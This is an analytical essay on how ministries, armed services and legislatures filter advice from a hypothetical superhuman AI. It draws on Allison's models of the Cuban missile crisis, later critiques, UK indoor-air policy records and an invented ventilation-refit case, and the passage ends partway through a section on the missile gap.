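# Bureaucratic politics and organizational routines as filters on advice from superhuman AI

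## The question and the terms it needs

Governments act through organizations, so a recommendation that persuades a president or prime minister takes effect only after ministries, agencies, armed services and legislatures have done their parts. Each has its own procedures, budget, legal duties and limited time. Political scientists have long studied what these bodies do to the advice that reaches them. A superhuman AI, meaning one with better judgement than any human expert, would make their effect easier to isolate, because governments could no longer use the usual excuse that the advice was poor. Superhuman advice means a recommendation from such an AI. A filter is any feature of an organization or procedure that changes which recommendations a government acts on, or in what form.

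In an invented case, an AI advises a government to refit the ventilation of all its public buildings within a year. Dirty indoor air makes people ill, and the AI has correctly calculated that the refit would pay for itself through fewer sick days and hospital stays. The health ministry would like the result but runs few buildings apart from hospitals. The building ministry writes the ventilation code, which affects new construction far more than older buildings. The education ministry is responsible for schools and would have to close classrooms during the work. The finance ministry would pay for the refit and the extra heating afterwards but get none of the credit. All four ministers may still think the advice is sound.

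England has a very similar problem. The building engineers' institution CIBSE (2026) told a committee of MPs that people spend up to 90% of their time indoors and that the country has no enforceable standards for indoor air. The junior health minister Ashley Dalton described a cross-government working group on indoor air in an April 2025 parliamentary answer, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Air Pollution* (2025). The answer lists eleven departments and other public bodies that had taken part, but not the Treasury. The group had met five times since September 2021, most recently in July 2023, and no minister had attended any of the meetings.

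### From advice to action

A recommendation passes through roughly six stages before it takes effect. Different people act at each stage, and they also vary between ministries, armed services and legislatures.

| Stage | Ministry | Armed service | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda: the problem gets attention | The minister and the private office decide what gets a meeting | The service chief's staff and field commanders raise a need | Party leaders and committee chairs decide what gets a hearing |
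| Option: someone drafts a course of action | Policy officials, lawyers and economists | Planning staffs | Committee staff and legal drafters |
| Decision: someone with authority chooses | The minister, or the cabinet where several ministries have a stake | The service chief, or the defence minister on larger matters | Members vote, usually in committee and then in the full chamber |
| Order: the choice becomes an instruction | Officials issue regulations, circulars and guidance | Commanders pass orders down the chain | A statute directs a ministry or agency to act |
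| Budget: money follows | The finance ministry agrees a sum and the ministry's own finance staff divide it | Programme staff compete for a share of the defence budget | Members vote the funds |
| Execution: people do the work | Agencies, local authorities and contractors | Units, depots and purchasing officers | None directly; committees question those who do it |

Being on the agenda doesn't commit a government to act. A teaching page from the University of Auckland, following the political scientist John Kingdon, likens the agenda to a laundry list of items that a government is seriously considering, before anyone has decided how to address the problem or whether any solution will go ahead. The AI's memo on ventilation could sit on that list for years.

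If the advice gets past, officials have to turn one sentence into something a minister can sign, which means specifying which buildings to refit, to what standard, under which law and with whose contractors. They can easily change "within a year" to "in phases" before any politician has seen the paper. An inquiry into indoor air, opened by the parliament of New South Wales in November 2025, gives a sense of the pace. NSW Parliament's *Submissions open for indoor air quality inquiry* (2025) quoted the inquiry's chair, Amanda Cohn, on the lack of any regulation of indoor air. Eleven months later, *From Best Practice to Policy* (Noonan, 2026) described the inquiry's report, which made 38 recommendations, including a lead minister, a state strategy, and air sensors and mechanical ventilation in public school classrooms. (Noonan works for an institute that promotes its own building standard and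 gave evidence to the inquiry, so readers should discount the enthusiasm somewhat.) The inquiry took most of the time the AI allows for the whole refit, and it produced only options for the government to consider.

After a decision is made, officials must still issue instructions, fund the work and carry it out. The University of Texas' *The Public Policy Process* explains that the US Congress must generally authorize a policy before it can appropriate money for it, and that it appropriates money year by year. A law ordering the refit could therefore pass without being funded. Even if the work is funded and done, nobody may check the result. CIBSE reports that many buildings in England are signed off without anyone confirming that the ventilation delivers the airflow in the design. A ministry could announce in good faith that the refit was complete when the air in half the classrooms had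 barely changed.

Real policies jump between these stages, and money sometimes comes before the order. The list still helps identify where a recommendation stopped.

### What it means to own a recommendation

An owner is a single organization with the authority, the means and a reason to carry out a recommendation. The refit in the ventilation case has no owner because the health ministry has a reason to do it, the building ministry has authority over the code, the education ministry controls access to the schools, and the finance ministry has the money.

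Ownership is a matter of degree, and outdoor air in England comes much closer to having an owner. In April 2026 a junior environment minister reported to Parliament on the government's steps to meet air quality standards, as section 80A of the Environment Act 1995 requires (Hardy, 2026). If the standards are missed, Parliament knows which department to ask. But the department lacks some of the means to meet them, since much of the pollution comes from traffic. The Environmental Audit Committee's *Air Pollution in England* (2026) lists ministers from health, transport and environment as witnesses at a hearing that September.

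For indoor air the degree is low. Policy Connect's *Clean Air at Home Manifesto* (2024) observed that responsibility is spread across several policy areas, which can hinder action, and asked for a designated minister. In one example, recorded by Parallel Parliament, an MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions for a duty to measure and report indoor pollutants in public buildings. The department answered that the Health and Safety Executive regulates workplaces, that it expects businesses to manage risks such as fumes and dust, and that it had no plans for such a duty in workplaces. The reply was proper for a body with that remit, but it did not cover pupils or library readers, so the question about public buildings remained unanswered.

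### Absorbed, distorted, ignored

A government absorbs a recommendation when it carries it out largely as it stands. The aftermath of Dieselgate, the scandal over carmakers who cheated in emissions tests, is a fair example. The atmospheric scientist Roy Harrison told MPs, in the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), that nitrogen dioxide in the air had hardly changed for years although engines seemed to be getting cleaner. Regulators then added tests in real driving, and emissions of nitrogen oxides from road traffic fell hugely. Harrison thought this was probably the main reason air quality improved. The remedy went into a testing system that already had rules, staff and a regulator, and it had a scandal behind it, which most good advice does not.

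Distortion is acting on a recommendation after an organization has altered it. According to Parallel Parliament's *Air Pollution* (2025), a second page with the same title, Dalton was asked in June 2025 what the health department was doing to deliver an indoor air strategy across departments. Dalton replied that the department worked with others on air quality, including on damp and mould in homes through social housing standards. Damp is a real hazard, but the work on it was much narrower than a strategy for indoor air. The exchange doesn't establish that the housing work replaced the strategy; Dalton may have mentioned it only because it was the closest existing work. For the AI's refit, the equivalent would be a grant scheme for mouldy schools that the government described as its response to the advice.

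An organization ignores a recommendation when it never acts on it and never gives reasons for rejecting it. In September 2023 Parliament's science office, POST, published a briefing on indoor air quality. When an MP asked what it implied for health policy, the department replied, as Parallel Parliament records, that it had made no specific policy assessment, and pointed to its continuing work on air quality. This is a mild case, since a briefing sets out evidence and choices without demanding anything. Still, the reply gave no reason for or against any of the briefing's suggestions.

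Rejecting advice for good reasons is none of these. In August 2026 an MP asked about requiring thermometers in classrooms. The minister Stephen Timms replied the next month, in UK Parliament's *Thermometers* (2026), that regulations from 1992 already require enough thermometers in indoor workplaces, including schools, so the government planned no new rule. Whether schools comply is open to dispute, but the minister had considered the idea and given a reason that anyone can check. The refit might also be rejected for good reasons. POST notes a trade-off between better ventilation and lower energy use in buildings, and a legislature that fully understood the AI's figures might still prefer to spend the money on housing. Stated reasons can be pretexts, but an adviser can at least respond to them.

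### The argument for leaving it to the AI

Some people who expect superintelligent AI would say that this can wait, along with all other work except on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets out the argument as a dilemma. If a superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it takes over and no other preparation matters. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems, presumably including slow ministries.

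They accept this for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if an AI will soon do it far better, and they would put little early effort into nanotechnology, which probably comes late. But they object that other problems arrive before AI can help, or can be solved only for a while. A group might use a moderately capable AI to seize a country, and a later, wiser AI could hardly undo this if the group controlled it. Rival states might agree to share power while neither knows who will win the race, but the winner would have no reason to agree afterwards.

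Part of their reply concerns institutions. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. Terms of office also last years, so most of the officials who receive the advice will have been elected or appointed before it arrives. Procurement rules or worries about data privacy may keep a political leader from using advanced AI when a decision is due. Leaders with full access may still follow only the advice they find intuitively appealing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but instead choose advisers largely for acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity.

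Of these points, the one about time is the hardest to overcome, because the election calendar doesn't depend on how good the advice is. The point about access depends partly on when it was made. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that civil servants on sensitive work in the US and UK could not easily use the most powerful models open to the general public. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, lists the American causes, including convoluted procurement, old computer systems, legal requirements, and staff who risk a good deal by trying something new and gain little if it works. Vaintrob thanks Moorhouse for comments on the piece, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Brookings' later *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that adoption had sped up significantly over three years but remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies. The United Arab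 Emirates has gone much further. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, its National Artificial Intelligence System was to become an advisory member of the cabinet and of all federal boards from January 2026, and Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes it as holding such seats. Governments can evidently waive the rules on access when they want to, though giving an AI system a seat on a board does not oblige anyone to follow its advice.

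The point about taste is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with human advisers. An AI might win over a reluctant leader by being visibly right many times in a row, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves suggest that AI forecasters could earn trust through a track record.

All of this mostly concerns whether advice reaches a leader and persuades them. In the ventilation case, the prime minister may agree on the first morning, but four ministries, a legislature and several thousand building managers still have to act before the air gets any cleaner. Graham Allison's models of government action, which trace decisions to organizational routines and to bargaining among officials, deal with this later stage.

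### Assuming that the advice is right

A commenter on the forum version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* complained that the paper takes for granted that people can align or control a superintelligence, which nobody has established in theory. The complaint is serious but concerns a different question. This report assumes that the AI's advice is correct and well meant, so the refit would do what the AI predicts and serve the aims the government has set itself. This assumption lets us attribute a failed recommendation to the institutions, since the fault could otherwise lie with the adviser.

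The officials in the story cannot assume that the AI's advice is correct. A building inspector who insists on trying the AI's plan in twenty schools first is acting reasonably, given what an inspector can know, and the trial would also expose a bad plan. So a filter that delays or blocks correct advice may still be worth keeping. That depends on how often the advice is bad, how much harm bad advice would do, and how much harm comes from delaying good advice.

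## Standard operating procedures and the options leaders can choose

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union was secretly installing in Cuba. President Kennedy met privately with a group of advisers, the ExCom, for a week before announcing a naval blockade. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev eventually withdrew the missiles. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) used the crisis to compare three explanations of what governments do. Model I treats a government as a single person who weighs the options and picks the best. Model II explains its actions as the output of large organizations following their routines, and Model III as the result of bargaining among officials. Allison developed the argument in an article in 1969 and a book in 1971. Allison and Zelikow rewrote most of that book as *Essence of Decision* (1999)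 once they had evidence from Soviet files and transcripts of Kennedy's secret recordings.

Under Model II, a leader can order only what some organization already knows how to do. Correct advice from an AI may therefore not be carried out even if it persuades the leader, whereas persuasion would be enough if Model I were a complete explanation.

### How Model II works

The model draws on Herbert Simon's argument that people have bounded rationality, meaning they cannot examine every option or foresee every consequence. They therefore choose the first option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Simon and James March applied this idea to organizations in 1958. Richard Cyert and March applied it to business firms in 1963, describing the firm as a coalition whose members want different things and cannot attend to every problem at once. Allison extended these ideas to governments.

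No leader can watch everything, so a government divides its problems among organizations and gives each one the power to act on its part. An organization that does the same work for decades recruits people suited to that work, promotes those who do it well and hears mostly from clients who care about it. Its staff become parochial as they come to see other matters in terms of that work. In the ventilation case, education officials would see the refit mainly as a problem of closed classrooms.

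Each organization handles its own part by following standard operating procedures. A program is a cluster of these procedures that together produce an action, such as answering an embassy's cable, and a repertoire is an organization's list of programs for one type of work. Programs let thousands of ordinary people act together without thinking each case through. Allison and Zelikow give the example of McDonald's, whose handbooks cover everything from building design to the cashier's parting words. Programs produce good results on average but can produce poor ones in unusual cases, and staff cannot easily change a program halfway through.

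When no program fits, officials look for an answer first near the symptom and then near what they already do. Because they stop at the first acceptable answer, the order in which ideas come up strongly affects which one they choose. If pupils at one school kept falling ill, officials would check that school's windows and boiler long before they questioned how the country certifies ventilation.

Organizations also avoid relying on forecasts. Allison and Zelikow compare them to a thermostat, which corrects today's temperature without predicting next month's. Organizations settle budgets and boundaries with their neighbours and prepare a few standard scenarios for the remaining uncertainty. For example, the US Tactical Air Command trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft, although they were more likely to support ground troops in limited wars like Vietnam. An AI that justified the refit by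 the sick days it would prevent over ten years would be giving the kind of reason such organizations find hardest to use.

The model therefore predicts that an organization will do tomorrow roughly what it does today. Allison allowed for exceptions after a disaster, after years of budget cuts, or when leaders committed to change have extra money to spend. Leaders also decide which organization runs which program and where. These choices can matter a great deal, but leaders have few options. In 1914, on Allison's account, Tsar Nicholas could order the Russian army to mobilize fully or not at all, because it had no program for partial mobilization.

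### The Soviet missile sites

The Soviet leadership decided to send the missiles to Cuba and left the details to the armed forces. The crews who installed them came from the Strategic Rocket Forces, which had never based such missiles abroad. According to Allison and Zelikow, the crews built what they would have built at home. Each medium-range site had the standard four launchers, and the longer-range launchers were the regulation 750 feet apart. The crews brought a spare missile for every pair of launchers, although the Americans would almost certainly have destroyed the sites before anyone could reload. Nobody strengthened the sites against attack, because the rocket forces had never done so in the Soviet Union and had no equipment for it.

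Some of this, such as the layout, might have had good engineering reasons, as Bendor and Hammond (1992) concede in *Rethinking Allison's Models*. The lack of camouflage is harder to explain that way. A member of the leadership had reported that Cuba's forests would hide the missiles. General Anatoli Gribkov, whom the General Staff sent to inspect the work, later wrote that only someone with no technical competence could have thought so, since each site had rows of fuel trucks, thick cables and large concrete slabs. The crews had no routine for camouflaging construction work, and they had orders to be ready for combat by early November. Working under nets would have been miserable in the tropical heat, and working only at night would have been slow.

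Yet a few days after Kennedy revealed the discovery, American analysts saw nets, plastic sheeting and canvas painted in disruptive patterns. The crews had already been able to camouflage the sites. Their routines determined what they did first, but a bad enough shock changed that within days. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the idea that leaders can choose only from fixed programs.

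The air defences are a closer parallel to what might happen to an AI's advice. Khrushchev had anti-aircraft missiles sent to Cuba first, to keep American spy planes away from the sites. When a spy plane flew over on 14 October, Soviet air defences observed it and did nothing. Their standing orders seem to have let them fire only if attacked. Allison and Zelikow infer that whoever wrote the orders had not been in the room when Khrushchev explained what the anti-aircraft missiles were for, though they also consider that the crews may have been unsure what they had seen. Similarly, an AI could give a prime minister excellent reasons for the refit that never reach a caretaker, who would receive only a circular.

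A planning unit created for the operation worked with Soviet intelligence to ship the missiles across the Atlantic, unload them and drive them to the sites without the Americans detecting any of it. A government can therefore do something new if it creates a unit for it. Secrecy slipped when the ordinary units took over. Soldiers disguised in slacks and sports shirts formed up in ranks of four at the docks, and some units decorated the ground outside their barracks with army insignia.

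Allison and Zelikow acknowledge that archival evidence has shown several of the original account's explanations to be wrong. In 1971 Allison guessed that Khrushchev had a crisis committee like Kennedy's and named its members, but Soviet records showed that those men were not there. His guess that Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey proved correct. The newer evidence also shows that there were nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, which the Americans learned about only late in the crisis. The first edition therefore lacked what is probably the most alarming example of a routine in the crisis. The coastal defence missiles had nuclear warheads because that was standard Soviet practice, and Allison and Zelikow found no sign that any leader had considered whether the practice made sense in Cuba.

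### The air strike and the blockade

Most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba. They proposed bombing the missile sites, storage depots, airfields and the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo, which would take at least 500 sorties. A general told Kennedy that a surgical strike could not be more than 90% effective. Kennedy chose the blockade, partly for this reason and partly because a surprise attack seemed too much like Pearl Harbor.

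Allison traced the estimate to the American manuals, which classified the missiles as "mobile". Planners therefore assumed the missiles might have moved since they were last photographed. In the second week somebody found that moving one took six days. Analysts reclassified the missiles as "movable", planners worked out a surgical strike in detail, and by the end of that week Kennedy could have ordered one. Planners had a reason besides habit for the larger plan, since bombing the airfields would have made retaliation harder. Still, the leaders lacked an option they wanted for a week because nobody had checked a definition, which a superhuman adviser would presumably have done on the first day.

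Routines also affected how quickly leaders learned things. On 12 September an American agent in Cuba saw the rear of a large missile, but such reports usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. On 19 September, before that report arrived, the intelligence chiefs concluded that the Soviet Union would not place offensive missiles in Cuba. A better adviser might have drawn more from the reports Washington already had, but would still have lacked the agent's report.

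The evidence about the Navy is thinner. Kennedy reportedly ordered the Navy to draw the blockade closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think, and early histories say that the Navy protested but gave in. Allison doubted that the Navy had given in. He calculated from the reported position of the first boarding that the destroyers were still on their original arc, 500 miles from the eastern tip of the island. His reconstruction relied heavily on a press report of a ship's position, and he admitted that it was somewhat speculative. In one anecdote, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, asked the head of the Navy how his ships would make the first interception, and the admiral waved the Navy's regulations at him and said it was all in there. If accurate, the story is a good example of Model II.

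All this comes from one crisis, which Allison chose to illustrate the models, so we cannot use it to estimate how often routines defeat a leader's wishes. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that even the revised edition fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unsolved. Hoyt (2000) noted that the revised edition followed several prominent critiques, including Bendor and Hammond's.

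### What a leader gets when ordering something new

If Model II is even roughly right, organizations will carry out a new recommendation by using the existing program closest to it. Suppose the prime minister orders the ventilation refit. The education ministry knows how to run a grant scheme, so it invites bids in the autumn, announces awards in the spring and lets contractors into the schools over the summer. The building ministry knows how to revise the building code, so it consults on a stricter one. The health ministry writes guidance. None of them refuses the order, and a year later each can truthfully report that it did its part. By then every school has a leaflet, new buildings face a tougher standard, and the schools that write good grant applications have better air.

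Allison similarly used the model to warn that projects requiring precise coordination among several organizations will probably fail, and that organizations rarely carry out a task outside their usual work as its designers intended. Leaders can try to change how organizations behave, but they have less effect than they expect. Franklin Roosevelt compared changing anything in the Navy to punching a feather bed, which ends up as it was before.

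### Bendor and Hammond's objections

Bendor and Hammond's first complaint is that the assumptions of Allison's models are unclear. They sort models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether multiple decision-makers share the same goals, and whether decision-makers reason perfectly. They then divide each type by whether the decision-makers have complete information.

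| | Perfectly rational | Imperfectly rational |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | Model I | Studies of individual leaders' psychology |
| Several, with the same goals | Pure problems of coordination | Model II, at first sight |
| Several, with conflicting goals | Model III, on one reading | Model II or Model III, on another reading |

Models II and III can fall into the same category because Allison put conflicting goals into both. This overlap matters for superhuman advice because an AI can supply missing information and make up for bad reasoning without giving four ministries the same goals. Shared goals would not be enough either. Bendor and Hammond stress that perfectly rational people who all want the same thing still have to work out who should tell what to whom. For example, four ministries devoted to clean air would still need to settle which classrooms close in which week.

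Bendor and Hammond mainly object to Allison's inference, in Model II, that simple rules produce simple, predictable behaviour. They show that this does not follow. Suppose a rule sets next year's number by multiplying this year's number by 3.7 and then by one minus this year's number. Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, and the numbers keep changing irregularly. The results look random, although the rule involves no chance and uses only the previous year's number. A more realistic example is a defence department that always spends a tenth of its budget on research. This rule is very simple, but it produces a stream of new weapons, each with its own procedures. Some agencies also have so many overlapping rules that an outsider cannot predict which one an official will apply.

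The example that bears most directly on advice is a rule for learning from experience. An administrator can use option x, which works with probability p, or option y, which works with a lower probability q, and knows neither number. Call the administrator's current propensity to choose x P. When the administrator tries x and it works, P rises to P + a(1 − P). When x fails, P falls to bP. The constants a and b lie between 0 and 1 and set how strongly the administrator reacts. The same equations govern y, whose propensity is 1 − P. In the long run the administrator chooses x in this share of cases:

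(1 − q) / [(1 − p) + (1 − q)]

The formula is exact when successes and failures carry equal weight (a = 1 − b). The reason is easiest to see in the extreme case, where the administrator keeps whatever just worked and switches after every failure. The administrator then abandons x after a fraction 1 − p of its tries and y after a fraction 1 − q. Over a long period, the administrator must switch as often one way as the other. If s is the share of tries that use x, then s(1 − p) = (1 − s)(1 − q), and solving for s gives the formula.

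Suppose a ministry can fit schools with mechanical ventilation, which works in 80% of them, or with window vents, which work in 50%. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the share of refits that use mechanical ventilation is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, so the ministry never settles on the better method. About 71% of its refits succeed, compared with 65% if it tossed a coin each time and 80% if it always used mechanical ventilation. Learning from experience therefore gives the ministry less than half of the possible improvement over tossing a coin.

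The AI would tell the ministry to use mechanical ventilation every time. This advice is correct even though the method fails in one school in five, but each failure makes the ministry more likely to return to the vents. If the method worked in 95% of schools, its share would rise to about 0.91, and a method that never failed would eventually replace the vents completely. But the best available option often fails, and an organization that learns in this way will keep abandoning it.

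The objection is sound, but it offers an adviser limited reassurance, because an agency can be unpredictable and still unresponsive to good advice. Bendor and Hammond also say that their argument is theoretical and that they are not claiming any real agency follows these rules.

Allison had likened leaders to chess players, whom the rules confine to a few kinds of move. Bendor and Hammond reply, more encouragingly, that six kinds of piece produce more possible games than anyone could ever play. If programs are like chess pieces, a government with a modest number of them can combine them in an enormous number of ways, and a superhuman adviser should be extremely good at finding good combinations. For the refit, it might suggest combining the schools' summer maintenance contracts with the fire inspectors' yearly visits. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a government has no single player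 who moves all the pieces, and each ministry runs its own programs.

Bendor and Hammond also argue that an organization need not share its members' limits. A person can attend to only one thing at a time, but an organization can divide a problem among people who become experts in their parts. It can also make success more reliable by duplicating work. While developing its Polaris missile, the US Navy had several teams work independently on a key component. If each of n independent teams has a probability p of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three teams with even odds, that chance is 87.5%.

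Simon, whose ideas Allison was using, viewed routines much more favorably, as habits that free people's attention for whatever is new. Bendor and Hammond attribute the difference to Simon comparing organizations with ordinary people working alone, while Allison compared them, at least implicitly, with the perfectly rational individual of Model I. Against that standard, routines looked like an obstacle. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States could have found the missiles and run a blockade if everyone had been inventing procedures on the spot.

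A superhuman AI would come much closer to Allison's standard of comparison. It could do most of the thinking, so dividing that up would matter less, but dividing up the physical work would matter as much as before because somebody would still have to survey the roof and hang the ducts.

### How much of the filter is left for the refit

Model II is weakest at explaining which options leaders get to consider, at least once they have an adviser who can notice that a "mobile" missile takes six days to move. It explains better what happens after the decision, when the difficulty of carrying it out depends on how much of the work is new to the people doing it.

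Much of the refit is familiar work, since contractors install ventilation all the time and schools let them in every summer. But to finish within a year, with only one summer available, the government would need either far more installers than the trade has trained or schools that can teach around building work during term, which few have practised on this scale. The AI could write a good procedure for either in an afternoon, but people would still have to learn it, and the first few hundred attempts would probably go badly.

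Inspection would be a bigger problem, because an inspectorate used to passing buildings without an airflow test would certify the refit by checking it against the drawings. The government could set up a special unit to measure the air, as the Soviet General Staff did for its shipping. The camouflage in Cuba suggests that ordinary staff can also change their routines within days, but the Soviet troops there did so after the American president had exposed them on television, and stale air in a classroom is unlikely to cause that kind of alarm. Without a special unit or such alarm, the refit would most likely be done over several summer holidays and pass inspection without anyone measuring the air.

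## Agency interests and expert advice as a weapon in turf disputes

An education ministry that turns the ventilation refit into a grant scheme may do so because it knows how to run one. Its officials may also have noticed that a grant scheme keeps the money under their control and lets head teachers decide when to close a classroom. Allison's Model III explains government action by these calculations and by the bargaining that follows when several agencies make them at once.

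### Players, stakes and channels

In Allison's Model III, a government is a group of people in particular jobs, whom he calls players. A player's job determines which discussions they can join, what others expect of them and whose loyalty they need. The American secretary of state, for instance, advises the president, negotiates with foreign governments and speaks for the department's staff. Pleasing one of them can annoy another. Lower-ranking officials draft most proposals, and members of Congress, journalists and lobbyists join in on particular questions.

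A player's stakes are whatever they could gain or lose from a decision, including the national interest as they see it, the health of their agency, favourite programs, friends and career. Allison did not think most officials were cynical about this. People who have spent decades in an agency come to believe that the country needs it to be strong, and they fight hard because they think they are right.

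How often a player wins depends on skill, reputation and bargaining advantages. Penn State's *Cuban Missile Crisis Essence of Decision discussion*, a summary for students, lists formal authority, expertise and control of information among these advantages. Losing weakens a player's reputation, so players save their effort for fights they expect to win. A health minister could be fully convinced by the AI's memo and still keep quiet because the finance minister usually wins arguments over money.

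An action-channel is a government's regular route for handling a type of question. It determines who takes part, when, and who carries out the result. If the refit enters government as a change to the building code, the building ministry writes the first draft and the other ministries comment on it. If it enters through the annual budget, the finance ministry can stop it before anyone has discussed air.

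Players bargain along these channels and often reach a result that none of them would have chosen. Suppose the education ministry gets the deadline extended, the finance ministry gets the refit limited to schools, and the building ministry gets a weaker standard that matches its code. If each concession preserves 60% of the benefit and the losses compound, only about 22% of the benefit is left (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), even though each ministry asked for something fairly moderate.

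Leaders can add to the damage while trying to get agreement. People often support a decision for different reasons, so a leader may have to word it vaguely to keep their support. Allison pointed out that carrying out a decision requires clear wording, because vague wording lets reluctant officials delay.

### Why agencies guard their autonomy

Allison summed up the effect of officials' positions on their views as "where you stand depends on where you sit". When the Navy and the Air Force fought over the B-36 bomber in the late 1940s, officials predictably sided with their own service. Admiral Radford testified that the bomber was a bad gamble with national security. The Air Force secretary, Stuart Symington, claimed that it could take off from America and destroy targets that armies would need years to reach.

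Agencies want more than money. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) lists the interests that writers on bureaucratic politics attributed to them: budget, autonomy, morale and the scope of their work. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, argued in 1974 that career officials often prefer less money with more control to more money with less control. The political scientist James Q. Wilson made a similar argument in 1989. He considered an agency autonomous when it had a distinct task, few rivals and few outsiders telling it what to do. One of his examples was J. Edgar Hoover, who long kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, partly for fear that drug money would corrupt its agents.

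Allison described how the Air Force protested loudly when President Kennedy's first defence budget gave it about 4% more money. Civilians in the defence secretary's office were puzzled until they saw that the Air Force's share of the whole defence budget had fallen.

Money alone may therefore not persuade an agency to take responsibility for a program. The prime minister could offer the health ministry the entire budget for the refit, along with the duty to manage building work in thousands of schools and libraries that other bodies run. A cautious health minister might well refuse, because the ministry would be blamed for delays it had little power to prevent.

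### Testing whether position predicts advice

In 2022 a political scientist published a large test of Allison's aphorism, covering 61 occasions from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's when American leaders considered using force. The author collected 382 documents, mainly minutes of meetings with the president and memos to him, and split them into 5,404 "speech acts" by 176 people. Each speech act is one person's uninterrupted contribution, whether a single word or a long memo.

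The author sorted 475 passages by hand by whether they were about an adversary's military forces or its politics, such as how united the regime was and how long it would fight. An algorithm trained on these passages sorted the rest and was about 88% accurate in tests. To measure uncertainty, the author counted words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". Word counts cannot measure hawkishness, because proposing conventional force is dovish if others want to use nuclear weapons and hawkish if others only want to send arms. The author therefore compared the positions of State Department officials and civilian Defense Department officials by hand.

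| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance that an agency's advice was mainly about the adversary's politics | 60% higher for State than for other agencies (22 percentage points, ± 16) |
| Words expressing uncertainty | 5.6% of State's words against 5.0% elsewhere, or 12% more (± 11) |
| The same, State against military advisers only | 18% more (± 14) |
| The same, with each side discussing its own speciality | 38% more (± 27) |
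| Which department was more aggressive | Defense in 30% of crises, State in 25%, no real difference in the rest |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the one for the overall difference in uncertainty only just excludes zero. The gap in political content shown in the table was no longer statistically significant when the author compared agencies within the same crisis, although a finer-grained score still showed one.

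Advisers' posts affected what they knew and how sure they sounded, but did not predict whether they wanted to use force. In 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia while Defense Secretary Melvin Laird approved. Three years later Laird opposed using heavy bombers against industrial sites around Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers consented.

Giving officials the same superhuman adviser should bring them closer together if they disagree mostly because each has only some of the information, but it may not if their agencies want different things. However, Allison thought that players who admit doubts tend to lose to players who are sure, so an AI that honestly gave a plan a 70% chance of success could lose the argument to a general who promised that it would work.

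The test uses hawkishness to measure an agency's interests, which is a rough measure because a defence department doesn't necessarily gain from a war and a foreign ministry sometimes wants a show of force. The author replies that if an agency's interests can change with every case, Model III can explain any outcome and so makes no predictions. That is a fair reply, but the measure is still rough. The comparison also leaves out uniformed officers. Its most important limit is that it covers crises in which the president was paying attention, and the author accepts that position may predict policy better at other times.

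*Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Rhodes 1994) examines a much more routine matter, what the US Navy buys. Naval officers belong to rival groups of aviators, submariners and surface sailors, and the chief of naval operations, who has great influence over the fleet, comes from one of these groups. If Model III works anywhere, it should work here. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface sailor, wrote that he had corrected his predecessors' bias towards aircraft.

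Rhodes found almost no evidence in the budgets that Navy chiefs favored their own branches. Aircraft took an average of 34.5% of the Navy's procurement money under Zumwalt and 35.5% under his three predecessors. The share was 31.6% under his immediate predecessor, so it rose under Zumwalt, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Across the budgets for 1956 to 1988, having an aviator in charge made no detectable difference to the share spent on aircraft. Submariners did not build more submarines either. Rhodes thought that officers' shared ideas about naval war explained the fleet better than their interests did.

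This is strong evidence against the simple claim that whoever holds the top job favors their own group, but weaker evidence against bargaining in general. Shares would also barely respond to a change of chief if the groups had settled on a truce that no single chief could break. Because Rhodes compared groups within one service, the results provide little evidence about how the Navy behaves towards the Air Force.

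Krasner objects that Model III neglects the president's power to appoint the players. A president chooses the heads of the large agencies, can dismiss them, and decides whose advice to hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy relied heavily on his brother Robert, whose job as attorney general did not entitle him to a part in it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was among the more peaceful advisers, and former officials such as Dean Acheson had no agency to defend. Krasner also considered the theory dangerous in a democracy, because voters cannot sensibly punish leaders for the actions of an uncontrollable bureaucracy.

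Krasner conceded that agencies can get their way when the president isn't paying attention. This concession matters much more for the refit than for advice on a nuclear crisis, because a prime minister who spends one morning on ventilation will leave the next several hundred decisions to the ministries.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, American officials feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The press called this expected lead the missile gap, and Kennedy made it a theme of his 1960 campaign. The intelligence agencies produced joint estimates of Soviet strength, in which any agency could record its dissent. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) describes the worst of these estimates, from December 1957, which indicated that the Soviet Union could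 have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

By 1960 the agencies were openly disagreeing. The table gives their figures for Soviet missiles on launchers, meaning ones ready to be fired.

| Estimate made in | Forecast for | Army and Navy | CIA or joint figure | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | about 140 | 140–200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
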